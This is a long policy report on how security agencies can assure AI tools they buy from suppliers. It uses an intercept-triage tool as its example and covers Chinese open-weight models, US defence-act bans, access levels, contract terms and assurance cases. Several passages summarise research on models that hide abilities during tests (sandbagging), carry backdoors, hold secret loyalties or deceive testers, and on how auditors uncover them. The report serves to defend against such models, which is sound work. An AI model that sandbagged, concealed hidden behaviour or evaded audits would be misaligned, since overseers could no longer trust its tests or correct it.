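Hidden components have become a political issue in the United States because many companies now build on Chinese open-weight models. In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party published a joint report on the practice. The committees' Republican chairmen warn that someone can download a model, adapt it, rename it and put it into other products without disclosing its origin.

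Their clearest example is Cursor, a popular coding tool. Its maker, Anysphere, built its Composer 2 model on one from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. According to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), this became public only after an independent developer identified the underlying model.

A similar model could affect the triage tool in two ways. The subcontractor might tune a Chinese model and sell the result under its own name. Or the prime contractor's engineers might write the ranking software with a coding assistant built on a Chinese model. In the second case, the model would not be a component of the tool, so a bill of materials might not list it. The agency should ask suppliers which AI they used to make the product, as well as which AI is in it.

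Purchase records are a poor way to find Chinese open-weight models, because anyone can download the weights without dealing with the developer. DoorDash, a food delivery company, told House committees that it had deployed 25 Chinese model families, each costing at least $5,000 to run. It had paid none of the developers, IANS reports. According to Bot Mutiny's blog post about the committees' report, *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), Chinese models made up 41% of downloads from the leading public site over the previous year.

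The companies in the committees' three case studies, including Airbnb, are commercial firms, not weapons or intelligence contractors. The cases show how people can lose track of a model's origin, but they are not evidence that this has happened in a classified system. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the committees want an AI bill of materials and a standard for recording where models come from. They also want to bar Chinese models from federal contract work. Three people told Reuters that the White House has discussed a milder measure, which would require companies to disclose publicly that they use Chinese models (*Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*, AsiaOne, 2026).

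### What section 1532 bans

American law already excludes some Chinese AI from defence work, though less than the committees want. AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1532*, an unofficial copy of the text, requires the Pentagon to remove AI made by the Chinese company DeepSeek from its systems and devices within 30 days of enactment. The ban also covers AI from High Flyer, the investment firm behind DeepSeek, and from companies that High Flyer owns, funds or supports, or in which it holds at least 20%. Contractors may not use this AI to perform a Pentagon contract, even if they leave it out of the product they deliver.

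The defence secretary only has to "consider" issuing guidance on other companies that make or provide AI and are based in a covered nation, are under its unmitigated ownership, control or influence, or appear on certain US government lists. The Congressional Research Service names the covered nations as China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Its summary describes a ban on systems from all four, but under section 1532 itself, the wider exclusion depends on the secretary's guidance and a finding that the AI poses a national security risk. The contractor ban widens only if he issues that guidance. Without it, section 1532 would not stop a contractor from using Composer 2, because the existing ban covers DeepSeek but not Moonshot.

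The secretary can waive either ban case by case on four grounds:

- scientifically valid research
- evaluation, training, testing or other analysis that national security requires
- counterterrorism, counterintelligence or other operational military activities
- mission-critical functions

The secretary must also take whatever steps he considers necessary to reduce the risks. The second ground for a waiver lets the Pentagon study DeepSeek's models, which it needs to do if opponents use them. The last two grounds are broad enough to cover much of what armed forces do, so the ban's strength depends heavily on how readily the secretary grants waivers.

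Section 1532 also leaves unclear whether the ban covers a DeepSeek model that another company has tuned and renamed. The ban extends to "successor" AI but does not define the word, and a lawyer could argue either way about whether DeepSeek developed the tuned version. A cautious buyer would ask for the model's full lineage and treat the tuned version as DeepSeek's. A separate provision, section 6604, covers American intelligence agencies. The Congressional Research Service describes it as requiring guidelines for removing DeepSeek and its successors from the agencies' systems.

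### Excluding a model or inspecting it

The case for excluding Chinese models is that they can behave differently in ways that ordinary evaluations may not detect, as the House Homeland Security Committee warns. The committee's report cites researchers who found that some of these models wrote less secure code when a prompt mentioned politically sensitive topics, according to Bot Mutiny. An agency that tested only neutral prompts would have missed this. Removing a model later can also be slow. DoorDash estimated that replacing one embedded in a larger system could take six months, although it could switch away from most of the others almost immediately.

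A Chinese model may also have a doubtful legal history. Distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs, can be legitimate. But *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), by the NSA, CISA and FBI, accuses six developers, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot, of doing it on a huge scale in breach of American companies' terms. An agency would find it awkward to defend a product built on a model made this way.

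An agency can examine an open-weight model more closely than a closed domestic service. It can compute the model's hash so that nobody can change the model unnoticed, run it on a network with no outside connection, test it for months and study its internal workings. With a closed service, the agency may see only the answers, and the supplier may replace the model without warning. The House committees accept that running a Chinese model on servers in the United States greatly reduces the risk of sending data to China, IANS reports.

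Even a long inspection of a model's weights may miss a hidden backdoor, because the weights are billions of numbers that engineers cannot read like ordinary code. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) notes that "open" models range from those released with code, training data and weights to those released with only the weights. An agency may therefore have all of a model's weights and still know nothing about its training data.

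For the triage tool, exclusion is probably the better choice. A model that ranked messages about one subject too low could do serious harm before anyone noticed, and the agency has alternatives. It could use an open-weight model from an allied country, or ask a domestic developer to hand over its weights under strict controls. It might lose some capability. According to Bot Mutiny, the best American open-weight model came tenth, behind six Chinese ones, in a ranking that the committees reviewed. But sorting short messages may not need the strongest model. The agency should test a domestic model as rigorously as it would a foreign one, because a developer's nationality is not evidence that its data was clean or its staff trustworthy.

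### Checking the suppliers themselves

When the provenance record contains too little information, Powell and Oswald suggest adding a supply-chain risk assessment, which can include a questionnaire on whether the supplier collected its data lawfully and ethically. Because a supplier can easily answer "yes", the agency should ask for details it can check, such as the date of each purchase, the seller's name and the clause that permits AI training.

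Officials can also visit the subcontractor's office, where they could ask an engineer to show who can change the weights and to retrieve the log of a recent change. They could also check whether the people on the supply-chain map actually do the work. Officials learn less from a visit about past events, such as how a data seller gathered messages three years ago. To compare suppliers, the agency can use an established framework such as the System of Trust from MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, or the Australian government's supply-chain principles for critical technology.

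The assessment should also cover the supplier's other customers, in case a hostile service is among them. Many customers will share the foundation model, so the agency should concentrate on the tuned version. A subcontractor that can't name its customers for confidentiality reasons may still be able to confirm that it has sold that version to nobody else. Open weights have a security drawback, even when they come from an ally, because the developer has no complete list of who has downloaded them, which makes this check useless.

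### When a supplier cannot or will not name its training data

If a supplier withholds its sources to protect a trade secret or avoid a copyright claim, the agency can offer to restrict the records to a few cleared people, or require disclosure in the contract. Neither will help if the records don't exist, as when a supplier bought data from a broker that kept none.

In both cases, the agency can ask narrower questions. The foundation model's developer may refuse to list its sources but agree to state when it stopped collecting data, how much it had in each of the tool's eight languages, and whether it used customers' inputs or stolen material. The agency could use these answers to decide where to test most heavily. It should record them as the developer's claims unless it sees evidence for them.

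If suppliers still won't disclose enough and no contract requires them to, Powell and Oswald leave the deploying body to complete the record as far as it can and then decide whether to accept the residual risk. Tests can make up for only some of the missing information. The agency can measure how well the triage tool handles dialect without knowing which messages its makers trained it on. It can also search for backdoors, though the results are less certain. But no test of the finished model can show that someone had the right to collect the training data. If the agency's lawyers need that answer before they can approve the tool, and the developer won't give it, the agency should choose another foundation model, even one that finds slightly fewer important messages.

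## Getting the supplier to provide access and evidence

An agency that has traced a product's origins still needs evidence of how the product behaves. How much it can collect depends on the access the supplier gives, which may range from a few published pages to the model's weights and the engineers who trained it. More access takes more of both sides' time and exposes more secrets, so the agency should start from the claims it needs to check.

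### What each level of access can support

Published documents, such as a model card, a licence or a page of test scores, are the lowest level. They set out the supplier's claims and the uses it rules out. If the developer of the triage tool's foundation model reports tests only in English, the agency knows it has no evidence yet for the tool's other seven languages. But documents can't show that the product matches its description. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), a paper on AI auditing, argues that auditors should at least be able to query a system, because the answers are concrete evidence about that system.

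Black-box queries let the agency send the triage tool its own labelled messages and check whether 95% of the important ones reach the top 2,000. Any failure the agency finds is real, but finding none proves much less, because testers can try only a tiny fraction of the possible messages. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, add that queries don't let an auditor study a system's parts separately. If the tool ranks an important message 40,000th, the agency may not learn whether the foundation model, the tuning or the ranking software caused the mistake. Asking the model to explain itself helps little, because its explanation often doesn't match the process that produced the answer.

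Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a supplier can choose whether customers see it. In *How to train your model organism* (2026), researchers planted biases in models and had an AI agent look for them. When the agent could only query a model, its success had a correlation of 0.79 with how often the model's written reasoning openly used the bias. An agency should therefore ask for the full reasoning, not a summary. Even then, reasoning that never mentions a bias is only weak evidence that the model doesn't have one.

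A supplier can also remove its safeguards for a test, either by switching off the filters on inputs and outputs or by providing a version that it never trained to refuse harmful requests. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, explain that this helps testers distinguish a refusal from a lack of ability. Removing safeguards is useful for testing the triage tool too, because a filter might block a message about building a bomb, which analysts need to see. Suppose the tool misses 10 important messages in a test but finds seven of them once the filters are off. The filters caused those seven misses, and more tuning would not have fixed them. The agency must still test the version it will use, since results without safeguards don't show how that version performs.

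Fine-tuning, further training on examples that the agency chooses, can reveal abilities that queries miss. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) examined models that researchers had trained to hide some of their ability during tests. Fine-tuning brought out the hidden performance where queries had failed, but it also improved some models that had hidden nothing. If the triage tool's score in one language jumps after fine-tuning, the agency can't tell from the jump alone whether the model had been underperforming or has learned something new. Fine-tuning can also show how easily someone could undo a model's safeguards. Casper and colleagues cite studies in which a small number of harmful examples was enough.

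White-box inspection lets testers examine the model's weights and its internal calculations as it runs. Testers can use those calculations to search for inputs that cause failures, which is usually faster than guessing. They can also look for evidence that a fault is absent. Suppose the agency worries that the triage tool ranks messages partly by the sender's dialect. By querying the tool, the agency can only collect examples that look fair. If a program can't identify the dialect from the model's internal signals, the agency has stronger evidence that dialect doesn't affect the ranking. Casper and colleagues give a similar example about users' political views. But testers can't tell from the weights whether anyone had the right to collect the training data.

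Auditors can answer some of the remaining questions by examining the supplier's records and talking to its staff. Training logs, data contracts, source code and internal test reports can show how the supplier obtained its data, what problems it found and whether it fixed them. Engineers can explain undocumented choices. They can also save auditors time by sharing fine-tuning settings that may have taken developers weeks or months to find. Records and interviews do not establish how well the triage tool works on real intercepts.

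### Is white-box access worth the trouble?

Recent experiments support white-box methods less strongly than Casper and colleagues did in 2024. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a secret geopolitical loyalty, and trained them not to confess. An AI investigator then examined each model and made 10 guesses about its hidden behaviour. It succeeded if any guess was right.

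| Tools available to the investigator | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus a second model that writes many varied texts for the target to continue | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus a white-box tool meant to push the target towards honesty | 22.3% |

Other white-box tools did better than the honesty tool. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% for one group of models but made almost no difference for another. Sheshadri and colleagues also found that the investigator sometimes ignored or failed to interpret useful evidence that a tool had turned up, so skilled staff might get more from the same access. The experiment compared only some uses of white-box access, mainly reading or steering a model's internal signals. It did not include fine-tuning by the investigator or attacks that use the model's internal calculations.

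The best black-box tools needed more control than a chat window offers. The investigator could give the model raw text to continue, or write the first words of its answer. An agency with limited money should probably ask for this control first and pay for white-box work when it has a specific question, such as the one about dialect. It shouldn't assume that one kind of access can replace another. For example, Charnock and colleagues argue that backdoors are very hard to detect with queries alone, even for an evaluator who has the full training dataset.

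The contract should list what the agency may do instead of promising a level such as "grey-box access" (partial access to a model's internals), because researchers define these levels differently. Charnock and colleagues count fine-tuning on custom data as grey-box access, while Casper and colleagues count it as white-box.

Testers also need enough time. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, according to Charnock and colleagues, but outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a week or less. The Pentagon wants new models in use within 30 days of release, and 20 business days would take up 28 of those calendar days unless the supplier granted access before release.

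### When the supplier has the decisive evidence

Some problems appear only in a supplier's own tests. Suppose the developer of the triage tool's foundation model tests a new version before release and finds that it deceives testers more often than the old one. A careful developer would hold the new version back, but a less careful one might release it and keep the results private. An agency without a right to see those results would have to discover the problem itself, perhaps after months of use.

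Charnock and colleagues point out that a model can look less dangerous than it is if the developer reports only tests run with safeguards on, because users may later find ways around those safeguards. Full results are useful even when a model passes, because the agency can use the tests the model barely passed to decide where to test it hardest.

A supplier that won't share full reports may still answer a narrow question. According to Charnock and colleagues, OpenAI once told METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. OpenAI's answer could have alerted METR to a serious conflict if there had been one, but METR could not check the answer without the underlying reports.

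### Why suppliers and customers both hold back

Suppliers worry that access will expose trade secrets. Even the probabilities that a model assigns to possible next words can reveal details of its size and design. The weights are more valuable still, because anyone who copies them has the model. In 2023, Meta shared its LLaMA model with approved outside researchers, and the full model, including its weights, ended up on a public file-sharing network (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, 2026).

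Suppliers have another reason to be cautious, which is that someone harmed by a product could use an internal report of a flaw to argue that the company knew about it. An outside assessor's findings could also embarrass the company, and supervising an assessor takes up engineers' time.

These concerns are reasonable, but they don't justify refusing all access. Casper and colleagues argue that auditors may be less likely than employees to pass know-how to competitors, because AI companies regularly recruit one another's researchers. Financial auditors already handle confidential records under professional rules and contracts.

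The agency has its own secrets to protect, because its test messages could reveal whose communications it intercepts, which languages it can read and what it considers important. If it sends them to a model on the supplier's servers, the supplier may be able to read them, but without them the supplier can't design tests for the real use. Government institutes can help, as the Washington think tank CEPA notes, because they have national security information that AI companies lack.

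### How to share evidence without giving away secrets

Using cleared supplier staff is often the simplest solution, and officials told Powell and Oswald that access to them was important. A cleared engineer from the triage tool's subcontractor could read the 10 important messages the tool missed and notice that most were in slang. She could then tell her uncleared colleagues only that the tuning data needs more informal speech. But a small firm may have no cleared staff, and waiting for clearance could use up much of a short procurement.

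Assessors could study a model in a secure facility at the supplier's offices, on computers from which they can't copy the weights. Casper and colleagues compare this with the International Atomic Energy Agency, which employs more than 300 inspectors to visit nuclear sites. But an intelligence agency can't easily take real intercepts to a company's office, so for the triage tool, the subcontractor would do better to install the tuned model on the agency's classified machines.

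Remote access can also protect the weights. Through a special interface, assessors can run white-box tests on the supplier's servers without being able to copy the model. Casper and colleagues also describe letting assessors develop tests on a mock model and mock data, then submit those tests to run on the real model and data. An agency could protect its messages in a similar way. It could give the subcontractor 1,000 invented messages in the same format as real intercepts, let the subcontractor write a test program, and then run the program on the real intercepts itself.

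In escrow, a neutral party holds the code, data or weights and releases them only on agreed terms. Powell and Oswald suggest using it to let auditors examine a supplier's intellectual property. For example, an auditor could search the subcontractor's 300,000 training messages for a known set of stolen data and report only whether any of it was there. Escrow can also help an agency keep a system running if the supplier fails or withdraws it.

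An independent assessor can see both sides' secrets and report only its conclusions. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025, according to Hurel and colleagues. But an agency can't assume it will get the same access as an institute. The RUSI commentary *Gatekeeping the Frontier* notes that AI companies have treated access by governments, independent evaluators and cybersecurity researchers differently. An agency that receives only an assessor's conclusion also needs to know what access the assessor had, since "no serious problems found" means little if the assessor could only query the model for two days. Finding enough qualified assessors is also difficult.

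### RUSI's framework for secure access

Hurel and colleagues' framework addresses suppliers' security concerns directly. The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, published it in May 2026 after three workshops and consultations that involved 39 experts in all. The framework uses three levels of access that Charnock and colleagues proposed:

- **AL1:** black-box queries and basic documentation.
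- **AL2:** some internal information, such as the probabilities of possible next words, with fine-tuning and more detail on training and tests.
- **AL3:** full access to weights, training data and development records.

An "Access–Risk Matrix" rates how much each type of access adds to risks such as theft of the model, tampering and stolen passwords. Permission to change a model's internals carries the most risk, because an attacker could use it to plant a backdoor or remove safeguards. Queries carry much less risk, though someone who collects enough answers can train an imitation of the model.

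For each risk, the framework lists technical, procedural and contractual controls and assigns each to the developer alone or to the developer and evaluator jointly. An agency could use these controls to answer a supplier that refuses all white-box access. For the triage tool, the agency might propose that two named assessors read the tuned weights for 10 days, on machines that can't export files. The machines would log every session, and the assessors' accounts would close automatically on the tenth day.

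The framework has limits for a security agency. Google supported the project, and the workshops did not cover access by government regulators or open-weight models. The risk ratings are indicative and rest partly on expert judgement, because companies disclose few incidents. Hurel and colleagues also don't define how much access is sufficient, and they focus on the risks that access creates for the developer. The agency therefore has to decide how much it needs to see, and add its own rules to protect classified test messages from the supplier.

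### Terms to put in the contract

A supplier may no longer be willing to help once it has been paid, so the agency should secure the evidence it needs before signing the contract. A police lawyer told Powell and Oswald that "contract is king." The Ministry of Defence's standard conditions are a poor starting point because, as CSIS points out, officials designed them around patents, designs and technical documents rather than training data or model weights.

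Powell and Oswald suggest most of the terms below, and CSIS proposes the upstream disclosure. The details are illustrative.

| Term | What the triage tool's contract could require |
|---|---|
| Audits and spot checks | The agency or an independent assessor can inspect records, code and tuned weights twice a year, and once more at two days' notice |
| Dataset trails | For every dataset, the supplier records the seller, date, licence and later changes |
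| Test results | The supplier hands over all accuracy, bias and security results, including failures, with the methods used |
| Snapshots | The supplier keeps a working copy of every version for two years |
| Fault reporting | The supplier reports any fault that could hide important messages within 24 hours and proposes a repair within five days |
| Use of the agency's data | Nobody trains a model on the agency's messages, queries or corrections without written permission |
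| Upstream disclosure | The supplier names the foundation model, other companies' components and the countries where computing takes place, at signing and after any material change |

The contract should give the agency a right to the results of failed tests, because a supplier that can choose which results to share might run 10 tests and report the best three. It should also give the agency a right to the test methods, because a score of 97% means little if the subcontractor tested the tool on messages much like those used to train it.

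Snapshots let investigators examine a failure after the tool has changed. If the tool misses a warning on 3 March and the supplier updates it on 10 March, investigators need the old version to rerun the message and find out why the tool missed it. The snapshot must include the ranking software, filters and settings as well as the weights. Storage needn't be expensive. A model with 70 billion weights takes up about 140 gigabytes at two bytes each, so 52 weekly copies would need about 7.3 terabytes. If the foundation model runs on its developer's servers, the agency can't make its own copy, and the developer would have to agree to keep the old version available.

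Analysts' corrections need as much protection as the intercepts, because each message an analyst moves up the list shows what the agency cares about. If the subcontractor trained on those corrections and sold the improved model elsewhere, another customer might benefit from the agency's knowledge or even extract traces of it.

A supplier may offer a warranty instead of disclosure, such as a promise that it collected its data lawfully. If the promise proved false, the agency could seek compensation, but it might already have used the tool for a year. Powell and Oswald accept that warranties can sometimes help with trade secrets, but warn that incomplete knowledge may not be good enough in national security. They also suggest a contract term on changes in a supplier's ownership, modelled on the National Security and Investment Act 2021, which lets the British government scrutinise takeovers.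 Otherwise, a hostile state's company might buy a supplier after an agency has approved it.

These terms bind only the companies that agree to them, so the prime contractor needs matching terms from the subcontractor and the foundation model's developer before it can make firm promises to the agency. A small subcontractor will probably agree, but a large developer may be unwilling to change its standard terms for one modest contract. The agency should find out whether it will while there is still time to choose another model.

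### What the Amsterdam and EU clauses offer

Powell and Oswald point to model clauses from the City of Amsterdam that security bodies could draw on instead of drafting everything from scratch. The clauses cover three kinds of openness. Technical transparency covers specifications, source code and data. Procedural transparency covers the choices and assumptions behind a system. Explainability requires the supplier to be able, where necessary, to explain an individual decision and provide information for legal proceedings.

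The EU published its own model clauses in September 2023, with one version for high-risk systems and another for the rest. They cover data governance, technical documentation, record-keeping, human oversight, robustness and cybersecurity. The clauses accompany the EU's AI Act, which does not apply to systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. A security body can still use the wording, though Powell and Oswald note that British lawyers would have to adapt it to the contract law of England and Wales.

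Amsterdam's clause on individual decisions would be useful for the triage tool. If a court or inquiry asked why the tool had ranked a message low, the agency would need the supplier's help to answer. Unlike a city, which can usually explain a decision to the resident it affects, an intelligence agency may have to explain itself in secret to a judge or an oversight body. The contract would therefore have to specify which supplier staff can help and what clearance they need.

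Defence and intelligence contracts also need stronger terms on matters less pressing for a city. Powell and Oswald recommend extra duties where a product includes a foundation model, open-source components or sensitive training data, and recommend that suppliers disclose other customers who might pose a security risk. An agency would also have to set rules for classified test data and for reporting the theft of model weights to people authorised to know.

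### New duties for American contractors

Section 1513 of the fiscal 2026 defence act requires the Pentagon to write a security framework for the AI it acquires and to make contractors follow it (AGORA, *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513*, 2025). The framework covers insider threats, poisoned data, counterfeit parts, tampering and theft, as well as monitoring and incident reporting. It applies to a system's weights, source code, training data and evaluation software. The strictest rules would apply to contractors with the most capable systems, and must give protection similar to that of the government's own national security systems.

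Section 1513 deals mainly with how contractors protect AI, and does not itself give the Pentagon a right to inspect a model or see a supplier's test results. It covers companies that have an agreement with the Pentagon, so if the Pentagon bought the triage tool, the subcontractor and the foundation model's developer might fall outside the rules unless the prime contractor had to pass the duties on to them.

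The section became law in December 2025, but contractors have no new duties under it until the Pentagon changes its procurement rules or takes similar action. Crowell & Moring's *CMMC For AI?* (2026) notes that the law sets no deadline for the framework or the contractors' duties. The law required only a status update to Congress by 16 June 2026. The history of the Pentagon's existing cybersecurity certification scheme for contractors suggests that the wait could be long. That scheme began with a provision in the fiscal 2020 act, and officials finalised it only in autumn 2025.

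The Senate bill on large AI contractors would give the Pentagon more information. Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, call it the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act of 2026. Besides the $100 million threshold, it sets some other conditions for which companies it covers. Vincent describes three deadlines:

- At least every 90 days, a company certifies that the information it has given the Pentagon is still accurate and complete.
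- Within 72 hours of discovery, it reports national security incidents, such as the theft of model weights.
- Within seven days of finding that an issue is material, it reports serious vulnerabilities or worrying behaviour by a model.

The seven-day rule may be weaker than it looks, because the seven days start only when the company finds that the issue is material. A company could spend two months investigating a model's deceptive answers before finding them material and still report on time. An agency could close this gap by asking in its own contract for a first notice when an investigation opens. The 90-day certificates would make executives responsible for what they tell the Pentagon, but they wouldn't be an independent check.

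The bill was still a proposal when Vincent reported on it on 8 October 2026. If it passes, the Pentagon will have 180 days to issue the regulations. Until then, Pentagon buyers who want these reports have to require them in individual contracts.

### Would strict terms drive away small firms?

Much of the cost of audits, records and security reports is the same whatever the size of the contract. If compliance costs £200,000 a year, that is 0.2% of a contract worth £100 million a year but 10% of one worth £2 million. A start-up might sell to banks instead, which would leave the armed forces even more dependent on the large contractors, although much of Britain's AI talent works elsewhere. Intellectual property is a particular concern. CSIS warns that some existing contract mechanisms can disadvantage small firms whose business depends on keeping their rights.

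One reply is to reduce the duties on smaller purchases. The $100 million threshold in the Senate bill would exempt most small firms, but it would also exempt the triage tool, whose contract might be worth only a few million. Because that tool decides which warnings analysts read, it can do more harm than a more expensive tool that drafts emails.

Scaling duties to risk works better. CSIS wants suppliers on the Ministry of Defence's three-month procurement route to provide evidence in proportion to the JSP 936 risk rating at each stage. Section 1513 similarly directs the Pentagon to tailor its rules to each contractor's work, and to weigh the rules' benefits against how much they would slow AI development. A firm selling a low-risk translation aid for public documents might provide only a data summary and its test results, while the triage tool's suppliers would face the full set of terms.

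A small firm with a high-risk product would still face a heavy burden, so the agency should share it. The agency could pay for the audits, provide the secure facility and use standard clauses so that the firm doesn't need to hire lawyers for every bid. It can also ask for inspection rights instead of ownership. If a subcontractor's main asset is its tuned weights, the right to inspect them on a classified machine gives the agency most of the evidence it needs and leaves the subcontractor free to sell its methods to other approved customers.

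## Assembling the assurance case

By now the agency has several kinds of evidence about the triage tool: its own requirements, an incomplete provenance record, the subcontractor's test scores, a signed bill of materials and notes from a site visit. An official who has to approve the tool can't judge it from this unorganised material. Powell and Oswald describe the assurance case as the central document that sets out such evidence as a logical argument that the system meets its requirements. The format matters because people tend to look for whatever the form has a box for, and because several organisations have to fill in the same form when a system comes from a supplier.

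### Three ways to document a system

A model card is a short file about one model, covering its purpose, training data, test results and known limits. Margaret Mitchell and her colleagues proposed the idea in 2018, and many companies now use Hugging Face's template. Developers can complete a card quickly, and because most cards share the same headings, a buyer can easily compare two of them. A good card also breaks results down, so the one for the triage tool's tuned model might give a separate score for each of the eight languages. But it would leave out everything around the model, including the prime contractor's ranking software and the analysts' screen, either of which could hide an important message. Software can now fill in a card automatically, but an official told Powell and Oswald that this takes away people's responsibility to consider what else a reader needs to know.

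A system card covers the whole finished product, including all its models and the safeguards outside them. Meta wrote one for the Instagram feed, and OpenAI's card for GPT-4 describes adversarial tests, expert consultations and safeguards. But companies have not agreed on what a system card should contain. GPT-4's is a long, free-form document, and an industry interviewee warned that the evidence in such a document can easily convince readers who don't notice what is missing. Powell and Oswald also found that the examples available in 2023 focused on technical tests, with little about legal compliance.

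In argument-based assurance, the writer states a goal, such as "the tool treats language groups fairly", divides it into smaller claims and attaches evidence to each, usually in a flowchart. Engineers have long used this method for safety-critical systems. It lets a reviewer see which evidence supports which claim, but a single goal such as explainability can need a very complicated chart, which few suppliers want to write and few officials have the skills to check. Products are also hard to compare because each case has its own structure. Reusable patterns for common goals would save some of this work.

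Model cards, system cards and assurance arguments can all contain unsupported claims. Model and system cards usually have no separate spaces for claims and evidence, so "Robust in eight languages" can appear beside a table of results and look just as reliable. One official said people can "just write down an opinion" in a model card. An argument makes missing evidence easier to spot, but its author can still cite a document that merely repeats the claim. For example, the evidence for "the supplier collected its data lawfully" might be a letter in which the supplier states that it did.

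### The six parts of the template

Powell and Oswald settled on a system card with fixed headings and a space for evidence beside each instruction. They want the supplier and the agency to complete it together. An agency that downloads an open-weight model and has no contact with its maker would have to fill in the whole card itself.

They reserve the part on mission and law for the agency, want both sides to complete the part on the supply chain, and expect industry's help to be useful for three parts in total. The other entries in the middle column of the table below follow from what each part covers.

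| Part | Who fills it in | What counts as evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Summary | The agency | Version and licence, names of the people who complete and review the card, main concerns marked red, amber or green |
| Mission and law | The agency alone | Legal powers and limits, comparison with non-AI methods, effects on staff, contract terms |
| Supply chain | Suppliers and agency together | Contacts at each company, provenance records, dataset audits, reports of site visits |
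| Performance and security | Suppliers, with the agency's own tests | Test results with reasons for each measure, red-team reports, compliance with security standards |
| Ethics | The agency, with suppliers' help | Impact assessments, fairness tests, outside audits |
| Iterative requirements | The agency, with update dates from suppliers | Staff training, ways to report errors, plans for dealing with harm, review dates |

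The summary is for senior people with little time. One of them told Powell and Oswald that they need "headline points" and the assurance that trusted experts have looked closely. But a green mark is a claim, so the agency should link each colour to the result that supports it.

The performance part should explain why the agency chose each measure. For example, if the triage tool just meets its target, its recall, the share of important messages that it finds, is 95%. Its precision, the share of its selections that are important, is only 9.5%, or 190 of the 2,000 messages that analysts read each day. A reader who sees only the precision might reject a good tool, because 9.5% looks low until it is compared with the full 100,000 messages, of which only one in 500 is important.

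Evidence on security is usually thinner. One official assumed that most companies were good at other kinds of testing, but thought security was "what they might be missing". The card allows several kinds of evidence, some much stronger than others. A supplier might offer a certificate for ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how an organisation manages its AI work. The certificate is evidence about the company, but it shows very little about whether this model has a backdoor. A red-team report on the exact version that the agency will run is stronger evidence. Powell and Oswald treat this part of the template as a first attempt.

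A single ethical principle will probably need several pieces of evidence, with an explanation of how they support the goal. The last part of the card sets dates for reviewing it. A review may be due even if the system has not changed, such as when the agency's permission to keep certain data is about to expire. If the agency wants to use the tool for a new purpose, it must at least update the card and may need to start a new one.

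Powell and Oswald treat the completed card as the assurance case, which by their definition needs a logical argument. But except in the ethics part, the template has no instruction to explain why the evidence supports a claim and no space for objections. That is probably good enough for a low-risk office tool. For the triage tool, the agency should add a written argument for the few claims on which its decision depends.

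### One set of tests or a choice of many

Someone also has to decide which tests count as evidence. One option is to give every system the same tests. Buyers can then rank competing products, and an agency can concentrate on making a small number of tests reliable. For example, the fairest way to compare triage tools from three firms would be to run them all on the same labelled messages.

The Ministry of Defence's Defence AI Centre is trying something similar. Its *Launching the AI Model Arena* describes a pilot platform on which suppliers demonstrate their models on defence tasks under standard conditions. The ministry hopes to use the platform to identify promising products.

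Powell and Oswald see several problems with relying on fixed tests alone. No single score can show whether a system is fair or explainable, so a fixed list tends to favour whatever is easy to measure. Tests that suit a chatbot for travel forms would be far too lax for the triage tool. Staff may also treat a pass as sufficient without considering whether the tests suited the product.

The alternative is a portfolio, a large collection of techniques from which a team chooses those that suit the use. The British government's guidance lists eight types, from impact assessments, which are meant to predict a system's effects on people, to formal verification, which uses mathematics to prove that a system meets a requirement. With a portfolio, an agency can demand more evidence where the stakes are higher and drop outdated tests.

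Powell and Oswald think this flexibility suits supplied AI especially well. Suppliers already have their own methods, such as Microsoft's fairness checklist, and an agency shouldn't reject sound evidence just because it comes in an unfamiliar form. Which tests are useful also depends on which stages the agency controls, since it can require a security standard from the beginning only if it has a say in the design. But interviewees described developers and policymakers as confused and overwhelmed by the number of standards, assessments and metrics. A supplier with a free choice can also pick the tests that make its product look good.

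Powell and Oswald's compromise is a short list of techniques that national security bodies have approved, with guidance on choosing between them and completed example cards for particular technologies. Suppliers would receive all this along with the template. They don't draw up the list themselves, but Powell and Oswald recommend the US Defense Department's Responsible AI Toolkit as an example to follow. Tradewind AI's *Overview of RAI Activities Throughout the Product Life Cycle*, part of that toolkit, prompts buyers to check whether they and the vendor have budgeted for keeping cards up to date, auditing components and eventually shutting the system down.

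The compromise makes sense for the triage tool, provided the agency picks the tests before it sees any supplier's results. It could require every bidder to take the same test on labelled intercepts, and let each choose its fairness and security tests from the approved list.

British bodies still seemed to lack such guidance nearly two years later. *Growing the UK's AI Assurance Market in Defence and Security* (Karner, Knack and colleagues, 2026), which drew on 15 interviews from August to October 2025, found that many organisations had no way to tell which technique suited their needs.

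### What British agencies and the armed forces use

GCHQ manages its models with Bailo, software it wrote and released for anyone to use. GCHQ's *What is Bailo?* describes a central store of models that encourages reuse and enforces consistent reviews. Each model has a card, and each new version is a separate release. According to GCHQ's *What is a Release?*, a technical reviewer and a senior responsible officer must both approve each release. Powell and Oswald describe the two stages as a technical assessment and a policy assessment. Anyone who then wants to use the model needs the senior officer's permission, as GCHQ's *What's an access request?* explains.

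The model's owner chooses both reviewers, so the two reviews are less independent than they may appear. Under GCHQ's *Model Card Lifecycle Review*, the owner also later checks whether the card is still accurate. Powell and Oswald want a clear separation between the people who complete a card and those who assess it. The public guides cover only the software, so an agency that runs Bailo may well have stricter rules of its own.

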